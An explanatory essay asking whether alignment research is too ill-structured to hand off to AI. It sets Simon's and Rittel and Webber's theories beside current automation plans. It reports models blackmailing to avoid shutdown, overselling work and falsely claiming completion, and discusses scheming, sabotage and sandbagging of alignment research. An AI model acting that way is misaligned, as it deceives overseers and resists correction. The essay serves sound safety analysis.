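# Whether alignment research is too ill-structured to hand off to AI systems

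## What it would mean to hand alignment research to AI systems

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers study how and why models misbehave, invent training methods that prevent misbehavior, and build tests that reveal it. AI developers now want AI systems to do a growing share of this research, and the most ambitious plans end with AI systems in charge of it.

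Many of the failures that alignment researchers study are mundane. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that models oversell their work, leave out problems, and claim to have finished when they have not. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recalls a more alarming failure in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Most of the early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Simple changes to training had almost eliminated this behaviour in Claude by late 2025. Leike still described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. The unsolved part is aligning systems whose work people can no longer follow, and eventually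 superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical alignment research, which means designing and running experiments once someone has settled what to aim for, from conceptual alignment research, which means working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Testing whether a new training method lowers a model's score on a deception benchmark is empirical work, while deciding whether the benchmark captures deception is conceptual. In practice, the same people often do both.

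Both kinds face the same obstacle, which is that nobody can safely give a very capable AI system the chance to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore study alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for how a model would behave when it could cause such harm. A proxy might be the score on an honesty test, the behaviour of a "model organism" (a model deliberately trained to have some flaw), or a reading from a probe of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the proxy implies about the system people are worried about.

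### Why developers want to automate it

The main argument for automating alignment research is that human researchers may be too slow on their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the development of still more capable ones. In the other, safe access to capable systems improves people's ability to handle the next ones safely. Carlsmith worries that the first loop will run on fast and plentiful AI labour while the second depends on human researchers, who are slow and few. Unless safety turns out to need little work, or developers hold back, the researchers would run out of time.

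The capabilities loop has clearly started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor.) These figures measure activity, and both companies warn against treating them as measures of the speed of progress. OpenAI nevertheless judges that it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

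OpenAI says such a researcher could also work on safety and alignment, but that it cannot assume progress there will keep pace with capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic gave much the same reason for its own work on automating alignment research, saying that it helps safety research keep up as AI begins to build itself. Another possible response is to slow down. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of a coordinated slowdown, partly to give alignment research time. Carlsmith also favours restraint, but doubts that developers and governments will manage much of it.

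A second argument concerns human researchers' time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier questions that need human judgement more. Their answer is an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. In their experiment, people chose the problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the score that defined success. Nine Claude agents then worked on it in parallel, each in its own isolated computing environment. The agents chose their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and reused one another's code.

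Assigning a problem to agents in this way is delegation, which falls well short of hand-off. Hand-off means transferring primary responsibility for alignment research, including the judgements it involves, from people to AI systems. Carlsmith uses the word more strictly, for the point at which people no longer play any meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Carlsmith also distinguishes hand-off from an earlier milestone, when AI can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People could still supervise AI at that stage, for instance by reviewing its work as it appears and stepping in only when they find a problem.

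### The plan, one generation at a time

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines several published proposals into one simple model of how a developer would get from delegation to hand-off. In this model, AI development is a sequence of agents, numbered from zero, each more capable than the last. At any given time, the developer has Agent N and is preparing Agent N+1.

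Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, study how to align Agent N+1. They produce techniques, experiments and test results, and the programme draws all of this together into an overall safety assessment. In the model this is an estimate of a single quantity:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

that is, the probability, given everything the research has found, that the next agent is not scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The definition leaves room for isolated bad behaviour, so an agent that sometimes cheats on a coding test is not a schemer on that account.

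Before the developer deploys Agent N+1, the assessment must show low risk and be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, if an assessor gave many agents a 95% chance of being free of scheming, about 95% of them should be. The format matters less, so the assessment could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's considered view. Bowkis and colleagues allow that a survey of research staff might serve as an implicit assessment.

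Once deployed, Agent N+1 helps study Agent N+2. Whoever assesses Agent N+1 must therefore also estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2.

The structure resembles a proof by induction. If Agent 0 is not scheming, and each agent can supply sound evidence about its successor, the chain can in principle reach a superintelligence that people could never have assessed directly. The hope is that each step in capability stays small enough for Agent N to handle the extra research that Agent N+1 requires. But the risk of a mistake grows with each generation. If, for illustration, each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 18%. The wrongly cleared agent would then help produce the evidence about its successor.

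### Early and late stages

As N grows, agents do a larger share of the work and take on harder tasks. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents try to improve scores on alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models' outputs for misbehaviour. People set the targets and broad research directions, and they assemble the overall safety assessment. That assessment depends on their judgement of whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has become better aligned or merely better at the metric, whether the tests cover enough situations, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

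Company accounts from 2026 mostly fit this description. Leike reported in January that Claude was writing almost all of the research code, running standard experiments largely on its own and doing most of the transcript reading. In June Anthropic found that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

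The division of labour is less clear-cut than it sounds, however. An agent that does automated red teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report. These choices are individually small, but together they shape the evidence people later use to make the large judgements.

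In the late stage the agents make many of those large judgements themselves. They invent new metrics and lines of research, and they increasingly write the overall safety assessments, which may come to use concepts and structures unfamiliar to people. People evaluate the finished work, give high-level direction and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a research grant. A funder can ask questions and refuse to renew the grant, but it did not run the experiments and may know much less about them than the grantee.

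### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Agents perform different kinds of tasks in the late stage than in the early one. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Leike.

A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. An everyday example is finding the key that opens a particular door. In research, proving a mathematical theorem is crisp because other mathematicians, or a computer program, can check the proof step by step.

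A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Drawing conclusions from a research paper is one example. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is another, since nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as a bus. Fuzziness alone need not be a serious obstacle, though. People recognise buses very well without a rule, and their answers make a good training signal for an AI system.

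The trouble comes with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. The errors lean in the same direction, so collecting more opinions will not cancel them out. For example, if every interviewer is swayed by confidence when predicting who will do well in a job, a larger panel will make the same mistake. In alignment, one such task is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether Agent N+1 is scheming. Whole scientific communities can go wrong in this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

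Fuzzy tasks resemble older concepts such as Herbert Simon's "ill-structured" problems, which may lack a definite test for a proposed solution, and Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's "wicked" planning problems.

### Three ways the plan can fail

Sabotage is the most dramatic possibility. If the developer wrongly concludes that Agent 0 is not scheming, the agent could plant errors in the research that people rely on to align its successors. It could also deliberately withhold good work that it is capable of producing, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging.

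The plan can also fail if Agent N and its human colleagues are unable to work out how to align Agent N+1. Carlsmith adds more practical versions of this failure, in which capable automated researchers exist but developers give them too little time, money or computing power. These outcomes are bad, but the developer knows that the problem remains unsolved and can decline to deploy the next agent.

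In the remaining case, the agents are not scheming and the research appears to succeed, but it contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The overall safety assessment looks convincing but is wrong, so the developer deploys a misaligned Agent N+1, believing it is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on undetected errors rather than sabotage or the missing solution. Undetected errors are also where the structure of the research matters most. Sabotage depends on what an agent is trying to do, whereas undetected errors can occur without bad intent on any task where mistakes can pass for good work.

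Whether alignment research is too ill-structured to hand off therefore depends on whether AI systems can do ill-structured research and whether anyone can tell if they did it well. These questions may have different answers. An AI system might come to weigh evidence about its successor better than any human expert without its overseers being able to confirm this. If a less able system wrote an equally persuasive but mistaken assessment, the overseers could not tell which assessment was right.

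## Two accounts of problems that lack structure

Much of the vocabulary researchers still use for problems without clear structure comes from two 1973 papers. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked whether computers could solve such problems with the methods they already had. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), the design professor Horst Rittel and the city planning professor Melvin Webber argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. Simon's conclusion was encouraging, unlike theirs, but the two papers address different questions, so both could be right.

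### What makes a problem well structured

Simon noted that "ill-structured" is a leftover category for whatever is not well structured. He therefore started from well-structured problems, using the idea of a problem space. A problem space contains every situation a solver might reach or consider while working on a problem, and the moves between those situations.

The psychologist Stephen Reed, who worked with Simon in 1975, gives an example of a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (2016). Five missionaries and five cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds three people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries in the boat or on either bank. The number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank and the position of the boat completely describe any situation. The whole problem space fits in one diagram,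 which shows that the shortest solution takes 11 crossings.

Simon thought that a formal definition was impossible. Instead, he called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six characteristics:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting situation, the goal, and every situation that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
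3. A problem space can represent the legal moves, and also any other moves that the solver might consider.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If solving the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's picture of what each action does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can find the information it needs with a practicable amount of search.

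The river puzzle comes close to meeting all six. Proving a theorem in formal logic fits less clearly, even though a computer can check any proposed proof line by line, because the solver may need ideas from outside the problem as stated. A mathematician might reason about the logical system itself instead of working inside it, or borrow the approach of a proof from a similar theorem. Read strictly, the fourth condition requires listing all such resources in advance, but the solver may think of the useful ones only halfway through. Simon pointed out that a proof that is out of reach in the original problem space may be easy to find in another. A problem can therefore have a perfect test for answers even though nobody can say beforehand what finding one will involve.

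Chess has the same difficulty and adds others. There is a best move in principle, but no player can search enough continuations to identify it. A chess program instead chooses the move that scores highest on an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how promising a position is. That move can still lose the game, just as a model with a good score on an alignment proxy can still be misaligned. Moves also can't be taken back, and the opponent's reply may produce a position the program did not expect, so it has to keep redefining the problem as the game goes on. Simon concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", when the player is choosing a single move, but ill structured over a whole game.

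How much structure a problem has also depends on who is solving it, because a computation that is feasible for one solver may be infeasible for another. Reed mentions checkers, for which the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced an unbeatable program in 2007. Hundreds of computers had worked for nearly two decades on the game, which has about 500 billion billion possible positions. The rules had not changed, but whether a player can always avoid losing, previously a matter of expert opinion, now had a definite answer.

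Simon thought that nearly all problems start out ill structured and gain structure when someone prepares them for a solver. In the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, people did this preparation by choosing the research problem and the score that defined success. Simon agreed that preparation takes up much of the effort in problem solving, but denied that it is the only real work. He and his colleague Allen Newell had argued that if it were, a person who worked on several similar puzzles in a row would find only the first one difficult, since the rest would need no new preparation.

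### How an architect designs a house

Simon then asked how anyone solves a problem that lacks these characteristics, using the example of an architect designing a house from scratch. The architect has no definite test for a good design at the start. Nobody can list all the options, which might include a geodesic dome or a building made of ice. Drawings and models predict only roughly how the finished building will behave. Simon gave the example of Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked.

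The client supplies a few requirements, such as the number of rooms and a budget. Thinking about them reminds the architect of other things the design must specify, such as the style of the house and the type of frame. The architect also breaks the design into parts. The house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs a roof and utilities, and the utilities include a heating system. By this point the work is much more definite. The heating system must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and an engineer can calculate whether a proposed system will do so. As in chess, the small problems are well structured even though the problem as a whole is ill structured.

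Simon turned this description into a design for a computer program with two main components. A problem solver works on the current small, well-structured problem. Meanwhile, a second mechanism detects familiar features in that problem and uses them to retrieve knowledge from a large long-term memory. This knowledge may add a constraint, subgoal or design option, so the problem solver then works on a slightly different problem. Information from the outside world can also change the problem. For instance, a robot that finds an obstacle missing from its internal map revises the map and plans again.

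The two components have to alternate because the problem solver can use only a little information at a time. Gathering everything relevant at the start would not help, because the solver would still have to find the right piece at each step. On this view, a problem looks ill structured largely because the solver has access to far more knowledge than it can use at once.

Organisations work similarly. Simon quoted a 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. Its most senior officers specified the speed, range, guns and armour, and the Director of Naval Construction drew up outline designs. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes, electricity and signalling then joined in turn, until about fourteen departments had taken part. The long-term memory was spread across these groups of experts, and the designers consulted each group when its subject came up. Each group had a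 fairly well-structured task, but the process as a whole met none of Simon's six criteria.

Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and fluid, and that AI would need no fundamentally new processes to solve the ill-structured ones. He thought programs could combine the methods that worked on puzzles with a large memory and ways to take in new information.

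He also admitted that this way of working has drawbacks. While concentrating on one part of a design, the architect may neglect its connections with the others. A later decision may undo an earlier one after the architect has forgotten the reasons for it. The finished house may then pass every test that someone thinks to apply at the end but violate a requirement it met halfway through, and the architect may not notice. Other important requirements may never occur to the architect.

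Good organisation reduces these risks. An architect can divide the work into parts that affect one another as little as possible, and make general decisions early so that they constrain the later ones. The Admiralty's departments held round-table conferences to settle conflicts between their requirements. But Simon admits that none of this guarantees that somebody will remember every requirement. For hand-off, this matters at least as much as his optimistic conclusion, because a machine could carry out every step of his process successfully and still produce a flawed result that looks finished.

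### Rittel and Webber's wicked problems

Rittel had introduced the term "wicked problem" at a Berkeley seminar in 1967, according to *Wicked problems* (2020), a literature review. He and Webber presented an early version of their paper in December 1969. At the time, American planners were borrowing methods from engineering, in which an analyst defines the problem, gathers the facts and works out a solution. Rittel and Webber thought these methods suited "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, but failed on wicked ones, such as reducing poverty or crime. By "wicked" they meant that the problems were tricky or malignant, without implying that anyone had bad intentions.

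They gave ten properties of wicked problems:

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
2. It has no stopping rule.
3. Its solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false.
4. There is no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution.
5. Every solution is a "one-shot operation", since planners cannot practise on the problem first.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, or all the permissible steps towards one.
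7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city planning a subway may closely resemble one that already has one, but some overlooked difference may turn out to be decisive.
8. Every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another problem. Street crime, for example, may be a symptom of poverty.
9. There are many ways to explain the problem, and the choice of explanation determines the kind of solution. Someone who blames crime on a shortage of police will propose a different remedy from someone who blames it on a surplus of guns.
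10. The planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists can propose a hypothesis that others later refute without incurring blame, whereas planners are responsible for what their decisions do to people.

The lack of a definitive formulation underlies much of the rest. With a tame problem, someone can write down everything a competent solver needs to know before the solver begins. Suppose a planner wants to describe poverty instead. Poverty partly means low income, which might come from a weak regional economy or from a lack of skills among workers. If skills are the cause, the problem includes the education system, and the planner has to ask what is wrong with that. Each step in describing the problem also points towards a particular solution, so the planner cannot finish describing the problem before starting to solve it.

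This is why Rittel and Webber doubted that mathematical optimisation could do the hardest part of planning. An optimisation model needs a set of possible plans, a list of constraints and a measure of performance. Given these, a computer can search for the highest-scoring plan. But choosing them is the wicked part of the problem, and probably matters more than the search. For example, a transport planner could design a bus network to minimise either the average journey time or the number of people who cannot reach a hospital within an hour. A computer might find the best network for either purpose, but its calculations would not show which purpose to choose.

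A planning problem has no stopping rule because it has no definitive formulation. Someone solving an equation knows when the work is done, but a planner can always learn more about the problem and might always find a better plan. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience, or because they decide the plan is good enough. If alignment research is like this, a developer will not be able to tell from its results alone when a system is ready to deploy.

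Planners also cannot fully test a plan after carrying it out. A new road affects where people live and work for decades, and later harms may outweigh the early benefits. Nobody can trace all of these effects. The people working on a tame problem, by contrast, can usually judge a solution right away.

Trial and error offers little help, because each trial has lasting consequences. A chess player who loses one game can try a different opening in the next, but a city that builds a freeway to see how it works cannot easily remove it. By then the city has spent the money and changed many people's lives, and any attempt to repair the damage raises another wicked problem.

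Rittel and Webber proposed replacing the engineering approach to planning with a process of argument. Participants propose ways of seeing the problem, criticise one another's proposals, and gradually develop a shared picture of the problem and its solution. Werner Kunz and Rittel had already designed a system to support such discussions in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). The system recorded the questions participants raised, the positions they took on each, and the arguments for and against each position. Such a record makes it harder for a planner to hide a controversial assumption in a formula, but it does not determine when the discussion should end or whose argument should prevail.

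### Where the two accounts part

The accounts have much in common, though their conclusions differ. Simon's architect and Rittel and Webber's planner both begin without a definite test of success or a complete list of options, and both learn what the problem is as they work on it.

The two accounts differ over where a test eventually comes from. In Simon's account, the architect gets new requirements from memory, reference books and specialists. When requirements clash, as they did on the battleship, the departments agree on a compromise and submit the design to a board for approval. Simon took the board's authority for granted. In Rittel and Webber's account, no one has that kind of authority. Many people have a stake in a new freeway and an equal claim to judge it, but their interests and values differ, and none of them can set a rule for what counts as a correct answer.

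Simon was therefore asking whether a machine can search for a solution while the problem keeps changing, whereas Rittel and Webber were asking who is entitled to say that the solution is good. A machine's success at the search would not settle their question. Even if a computer could design freeways more skilfully than any human planner, residents could still disagree about whether the city should build one. Nor does disagreement about a plan show that a machine could not have devised it.

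In the argument over automating alignment research, it is easy to confuse the question of what machines can do with the question of who should judge the results. Evidence that AI agents can explore an open-ended research problem supports Simon's view on the first question but doesn't answer the second.

### Testing Simon's claim

Simon supported his argument with examples rather than experiments. In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (1992), the cognitive scientist Vinod Goel later compared how people work on the two kinds of problem. Goel asked professional designers to think aloud for two to three hours while they worked. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a course to teach lay people to use a complicated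 computing system. For comparison, Goel used Newell and Simon's recordings of two students solving an arithmetic puzzle. The students had to replace each letter with a digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5.

Deductive inference accounted for 41% of the statements in the puzzle sessions but only 1.3% in the design sessions, where people relied mostly on memory and looser kinds of reasoning. The puzzle had a fixed end point, whereas the designers decided for themselves when they had finished, based on personal preference, professional standards and what they thought the client expected. Designers also tried to change the problem to suit solutions they already knew. An architect can reasonably suggest that a client renovate a house instead of building a new one, but a student who proposed changing the letters in the puzzle would no longer have been solving the problem they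 were given.

Goel's results also bear on Simon's worry about neglected connections. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts, with 1,122 possible connections between them, and considered only 7.4% of those connections. One of the students considered 20% of the possible connections between the six columns of the puzzle. In the puzzle, neglecting a connection can make the answer wrong, because a sum above 9 in one column carries over into the next. Designers have more freedom to choose which connections to consider, which keeps large design problems manageable but also means they can leave an important connection unexamined without breaking any rule.

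None of this refutes Simon. His theory describes problem solving at the level of individual mental steps, where Goel found the differences hard to see. They appeared only in how people organised those steps over a longer period. The study was also small and compared experienced professionals with undergraduates, so some of the differences may reflect expertise. It provides little evidence about whether the designs were good, since Goel was studying how people worked.

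Reed reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 40 years of research on puzzles, classroom exercises and design. The same basic methods appeared throughout, but they worked differently on less structured problems. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, people took 30 moves on average, while those given a helpful subgoal, or intermediate target, took only 20. Designers also set subgoals, but they return to earlier parts of their work and develop them further, whereas puzzle solvers gain little from revisiting a failed path.

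People also borrow from past solutions on every kind of problem, and this can mislead them. Reed cites an experiment in which people designed new toys after seeing examples. Their designs resembled the examples even when the experimenters had told them to avoid any resemblance.

Later research thus gives considerable support to Simon's account of the process of solving problems, but less guidance on how to recognise a good result when no agreed test exists. Experimenters can count moves in a river-crossing puzzle because everyone agrees on what counts as getting across.

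### The dispute over wickedness

*Wicked problems* found that fewer than ten papers a year used Rittel and Webber's term "wicked problem" between 1973 and 2001, but more than 200 a year did by 2017. It also analyzed 55 papers closely and found that researchers used the term to mean many different things.

The political scientist Guy Peters called the concept a fad in *What is so wicked about wicked problems?* (2017). Peters argued that very few policy problems qualify as wicked if they must have all ten properties. Food policy, which Peters had called wicked in earlier work, does not have all ten. People disagree about genetically modified crops and safety rules, but the basic question of how to grow enough safe and nutritious food is clear, and the problem has a recognisable solution in which people have enough to eat. Peters conceded that others might classify the same problem differently,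 because there are no clear rules for deciding whether a problem has each property. Peters and Tarpey then surveyed policy experts for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019), and the experts saw few if any problems as having all ten.

Defenders of the concept may reasonably object that requiring all ten is too demanding. Peters took this standard from a strict tradition of classification in political science, and also considered looser approaches in which a problem need only resemble the central idea. McCall and Burge (2016), in *Untangling wicked problems*, complained more generally that several authors had interpreted Rittel and Webber in ways that conflict with what the two wrote. But a looser standard lets in too many problems. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos criticised the concept in *De lömska lömska problemen* (2025), a Swedish article whose title means "the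 wicked, wicked problems". In an English summary from the Institute for Futures Studies, they note that a broad reading makes every social problem wicked, while a narrow reading excludes almost all of them.

Arrhenius and Roussos also think that Rittel and Webber misunderstood science, because many scientific problems are hard to define and have no clear test for a solution. One of their examples is climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Researchers disagree about how to model it, and the choice of model affects decisions of great political and moral importance. Social scientists, meanwhile, have become better at testing policies. The economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared a Nobel prize in 2019 for using field experiments to study ways of reducing poverty.

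Such experiments are good evidence against Rittel and Webber's claim that the search for a scientific basis for social policy must fail. However, they do little to weaken the argument about measures of performance. An experiment can show that one programme raises school attendance more than another, but someone still has to decide that attendance is the right thing to measure.

Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker took the comparison with science further in *Design, Science and Wicked Problems* (2013). They traced all ten properties to three sources: people have limited knowledge and resources, the systems they study are complex, and the problems involve judgements about what is worth achieving. Scientists face all three. If Farrell and Hooker are right, alignment research could have wicked features and still be open to systematic study, since sciences that make steady progress have them too.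 Their wider claim that science and design are alike drew strong objections. In *Science and design revisited*, their opponents still called it highly controversial, but suggested that the two sides had partly been talking past each other.

Other critics would abandon the category. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, argue that policy problems differ in degree, and that a problem becomes especially difficult when the people involved remain far apart politically. Practitioners make progress by breaking such a problem into smaller questions, finding partial answers and negotiating over the rest. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts* instead defends wicked and tame as distinct types of difficulty, but drops Rittel and Webber's idea that wicked problems belong to social policy and tame ones to science.

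When deciding what to delegate, knowing why a task lacks a test is more useful than knowing whether it counts as "wicked". Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, distinguish uncertainty about facts from disagreement about values. A problem is fully structured when people are confident about the relevant facts and agree on what they want, and fully unstructured when neither is true. Many problems fall in between: people agree on the goal but do not know how to reach it, or they know what each option would do but disagree about which outcome is best.

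Alignment research includes both kinds of difficulty. Whether a particular AI system is scheming is a question of fact. Nobody can yet answer it reliably, but better experiments could in principle help. How much risk of scheming a developer may impose on everyone else is partly a question of values. More accurate research would inform the answer, but it would not give human or AI researchers the authority to decide.

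## The case that alignment research can be handed over in stages

Supporters of automation argue that people can already check some alignment research, that AI systems can take over that part first, and that the results will help people check the rest. They don't usually claim that all alignment research has a clear test of success.

### A minimal viable product for alignment

Jan Leike made an early version of this argument in 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI. Leike reasoned that people can solve only a small share of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment might be out of reach. Leike therefore proposed a smaller goal, a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The product would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more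 capable systems.

Such a system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas in parallel. It could do the research without access to the open internet. It would not have to share everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told people something helpful. Leike also hoped that organisations could turn money into progress by buying computing power.

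The plan relies on people being able to recognise good research. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to come up with one, and wondered how good the best of a million machine-generated ideas might be. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike again said that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research.

Leike also responded to doubts that people could judge this research. He argued that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers, so poor judgement would hold back every approach to alignment, with or without automation.

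Leike thought the main drawback was that a system capable of alignment research might speed up AI development even more, since the daily work in the two fields is so similar. But Leike expected developers to automate AI development anyway.

OpenAI adopted the plan in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the team had given itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. The team would first build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike admitted that year that he did not know how to align a superintelligence, but he thought aligning the next generation of models would be much easier.

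### What Leike and Anthropic propose now

Leike's goal had changed little by January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that people need to build a model as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Human researchers should still be able to follow such a model's work, since alignment is their field. Leike also expected the model to come from many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way.

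Leike thinks several areas of alignment research already have usable measures of progress. One is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave and a second AI system judges the result. For areas without a measure, Leike suggests writing a rubric, or list of marking criteria, and letting automated researchers try to score well on it. People would then revise the rubric until it became hard to cheat, which in Simon's terms would be preparing the problem for the solver.

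"Research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, is harder to put in a rubric. Leike suggests training models on examples of it. Alternatively, models could try many ideas, discard the uninteresting results and replicate the best ones many times. Leike argues that even if none of this works, automating the engineering would save a lot of time, because decisions about taste take up very little of the working day. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI assistants and coding tools. But a decision can be important even if it takes little time, since a researcher might choose a question in an afternoon and then spend three months running experiments on it.

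Anthropic similarly wants to hand over well-specified problems so that its researchers can work on vaguer ones. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the company chose its first test problem for its single, objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are less neat. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could partly make up for AI agents' lack of research taste. The main bottleneck would then be evaluating research rather than thinking of ideas. If the agents found a much better way for weak models to supervise strong ones, Anthropic could also use that method to train the agents on fuzzier tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project.

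For now, people still decide what to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) proposes that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that score well, and people refine what the agents find.

### Ranking research by how people can check it

Joe Carlsmith makes the most detailed case for working in stages. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for AI that can safely match top human experts at alignment research. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. So people might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't solve the whole problem unaided. Carlsmith adds that hardly anyone expects people to build superintelligence without help from AI, so it is natural to look for ways to use AI's help in alignment too.

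Whether this route is open depends largely on whether people can evaluate the research. Carlsmith divides research into three broad kinds, from easiest to hardest to evaluate:

1. In "number go up" research, the main question is whether a precise measurement improved. An alignment example is reducing how often a model flatters its users.
2. In "normal science", evaluators also ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it and what to test next. Biology and physics work this way, and Carlsmith puts mathematics here too.
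3. In conceptual research, evaluators can only think and argue about the work. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are typical examples.

Carlsmith attributes normal science's good record of reaching agreement to empirical feedback and formal methods. Researchers can test an idea, revise it and test it again, or they can use a formal method such as checking a mathematical proof. Fields with less of either tend to progress more slowly. Neuroscientists, for instance, have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

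The ranking depends on how people check a piece of research, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Some highly mathematical work does count, because a computer that can verify a theorem about "agents" still cannot verify that the theorem's definition of an agent captures what people are worried about.

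Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research looks like normal science, such as an experiment that tested whether auditors could detect hidden objectives in language models. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can directly observe and alter a model's internal activity and run experiments at computer speed. Other alignment work is conceptual, such as describing how future systems might become dangerous, planning overall strategy and writing safety cases.

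### Checking the work and checking the worker

Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines the process that produced it. A physicist deciding whether to trust a string theory textbook could read it and check its claims. Someone who knows no physics could instead ask about the authors' reputations and whether other experts had reviewed it.

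Most real evaluations combine the two. An employer who reviews a programmer's code might catch any honest mistake but miss a bug the programmer deliberately hid. The review can still be good enough if the employer has separate reasons to think the programmer is honest.

For automated research, output-focused evaluation includes human review and methods such as debate, in which other AI systems help the reviewer. Process-focused evaluation becomes more important when these methods are weak. It tries to establish whether an AI system that does good work where people can check it will also do good work where they can't. Suppose people can evaluate answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which would give them some evidence about how it would do on level 3.

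Tools that reveal what a model is thinking or trying to do could provide further evidence. If people could see that a model was doing its best to produce the research they wanted, they would have a reason to trust its work even if they couldn't evaluate it directly. Weaker tools could help by ruling out some kinds of deception.

These methods have to deal with problems that can arise even when a model is not scheming. The model might tell evaluators what they want to hear or cheat on the test, and the evaluators might not know how to judge its work.

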